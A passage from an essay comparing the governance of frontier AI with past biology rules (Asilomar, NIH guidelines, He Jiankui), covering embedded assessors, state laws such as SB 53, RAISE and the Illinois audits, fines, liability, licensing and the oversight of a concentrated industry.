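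Embedded assessors can see much that a visiting inspector would miss, including how staff respond when a test goes badly. They may also counter the bias that Berg noticed among his colleagues. But they have less power than the bank examiners they are compared to. A bank cannot refuse examiners, and the examiners' agency can order it to change, whereas METR can publish a damning report but cannot stop a training run.

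Three American states have begun to give company promises legal force. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires incident reports, protects whistleblowers, and makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. A company may still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

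Fines under the New York law reach $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing, so $1 million would pay for about 13 minutes. Bad publicity or a lawsuit would probably worry such a company more. None of the three laws requires a developer to get a licence before training or releasing a model.

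### What gave the biological rules their hold

The table compares what people stood to lose by ignoring some of these rules and promises.

| Rule or promise | Who made it | Main cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | Leading scientists | Disapproval from colleagues |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines, 1976 | NIH | Loss of grants and, later, no FDA approval |
| Chinese rules on editing embryos | Government | Prison, in He's case |
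| US pathogen policy, 2026 | White House | Loss of federal funds and a five-year bar on new grants |
| AI pause letter, 2023 | Researchers and campaigners | None |
| Original Anthropic pause commitment | Anthropic | Damage to its reputation |
| New York's RAISE Act | State legislature | A fine of up to $1 million for a first violation |

The Asilomar rules held mainly because university biologists in 1976 could not do without public funding. Governments have almost no comparable leverage over AI. They fund some academic AI research and buy AI services, so they could attach conditions to their grants and contracts, but a company that raises billions from investors can do without any particular grant or customer.

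Grace reports that Martin Rees, a British astronomer who writes about catastrophic risk, suspects the field's small size also made a voluntary consensus easier to reach. He thinks fiercer competition and commercial pressure would make one harder today. Thousands of people now work on frontier AI, but they know one another and many move between companies. Social pressure may therefore still affect whom a company can hire, though it has not so far led the companies to stop together.

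Personal danger gave biologists a selfish reason to follow the rules, and Manheim points out that AI engineers lack this reason. Legal liability could partly replace personal danger as a motive. Dworkin's talk on liability frightened the scientists at Asilomar into agreement, and OpenAI already faces lawsuits over harm to people who used ChatGPT. But the threat of a lawsuit deters harm to identifiable customers better than it deters a catastrophe, which might leave no company to pay damages.

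Licensing before sale is the easiest of the four for a government to copy. Grace found that companies, which many people had expected to ignore the recombinant DNA guidelines, followed them more rigorously than most universities did because they had more money for safety and strong incentives to comply. Commerce can therefore strengthen rules as well as erode them, if a company needs approval to reach its customers. Amodei's proposal to let the government block unacceptably risky models would create such a requirement for AI. A licence to sell would not cover a model that its developer uses only internally, so the requirement would have to begin at training.

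### Whether a few firms are easier to oversee

A field led by civilians can still be monitored. Risky biology can take place in thousands of universities, hospitals and companies, and He Jiankui needed only a small team. Far fewer organisations can afford to train a frontier model. A regulator could station examiners in all the leading American AI companies with a staff that would barely cover the laboratories of one large university. With so few organisations to watch, the kind of oversight used in biology may be easier to apply to AI than to biology itself.

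The small number should also make agreement easier. At Asilomar, about 150 people had to agree, and many thousands of others then had to comply. A joint pause in AI would need perhaps a dozen chief executives to agree, though they would have to make sure that competition law allowed them to coordinate.

But the same companies are racing one another, and each has more to lose from stopping than any laboratory had in 1975. State laws are also hard to enforce against a Chinese developer with no business in the United States. And a concentrated industry is easy to oversee only until one company publishes a model's weights, after which the regulator would have to deal with everyone who downloads them. Examiners would therefore need to see a model before its release and be able to contact someone who could delay it.

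For now, assessors are inside Anthropic and OpenAI because those companies invited them. Illinois's audits will not depend on an invitation, but the first are more than a year away.
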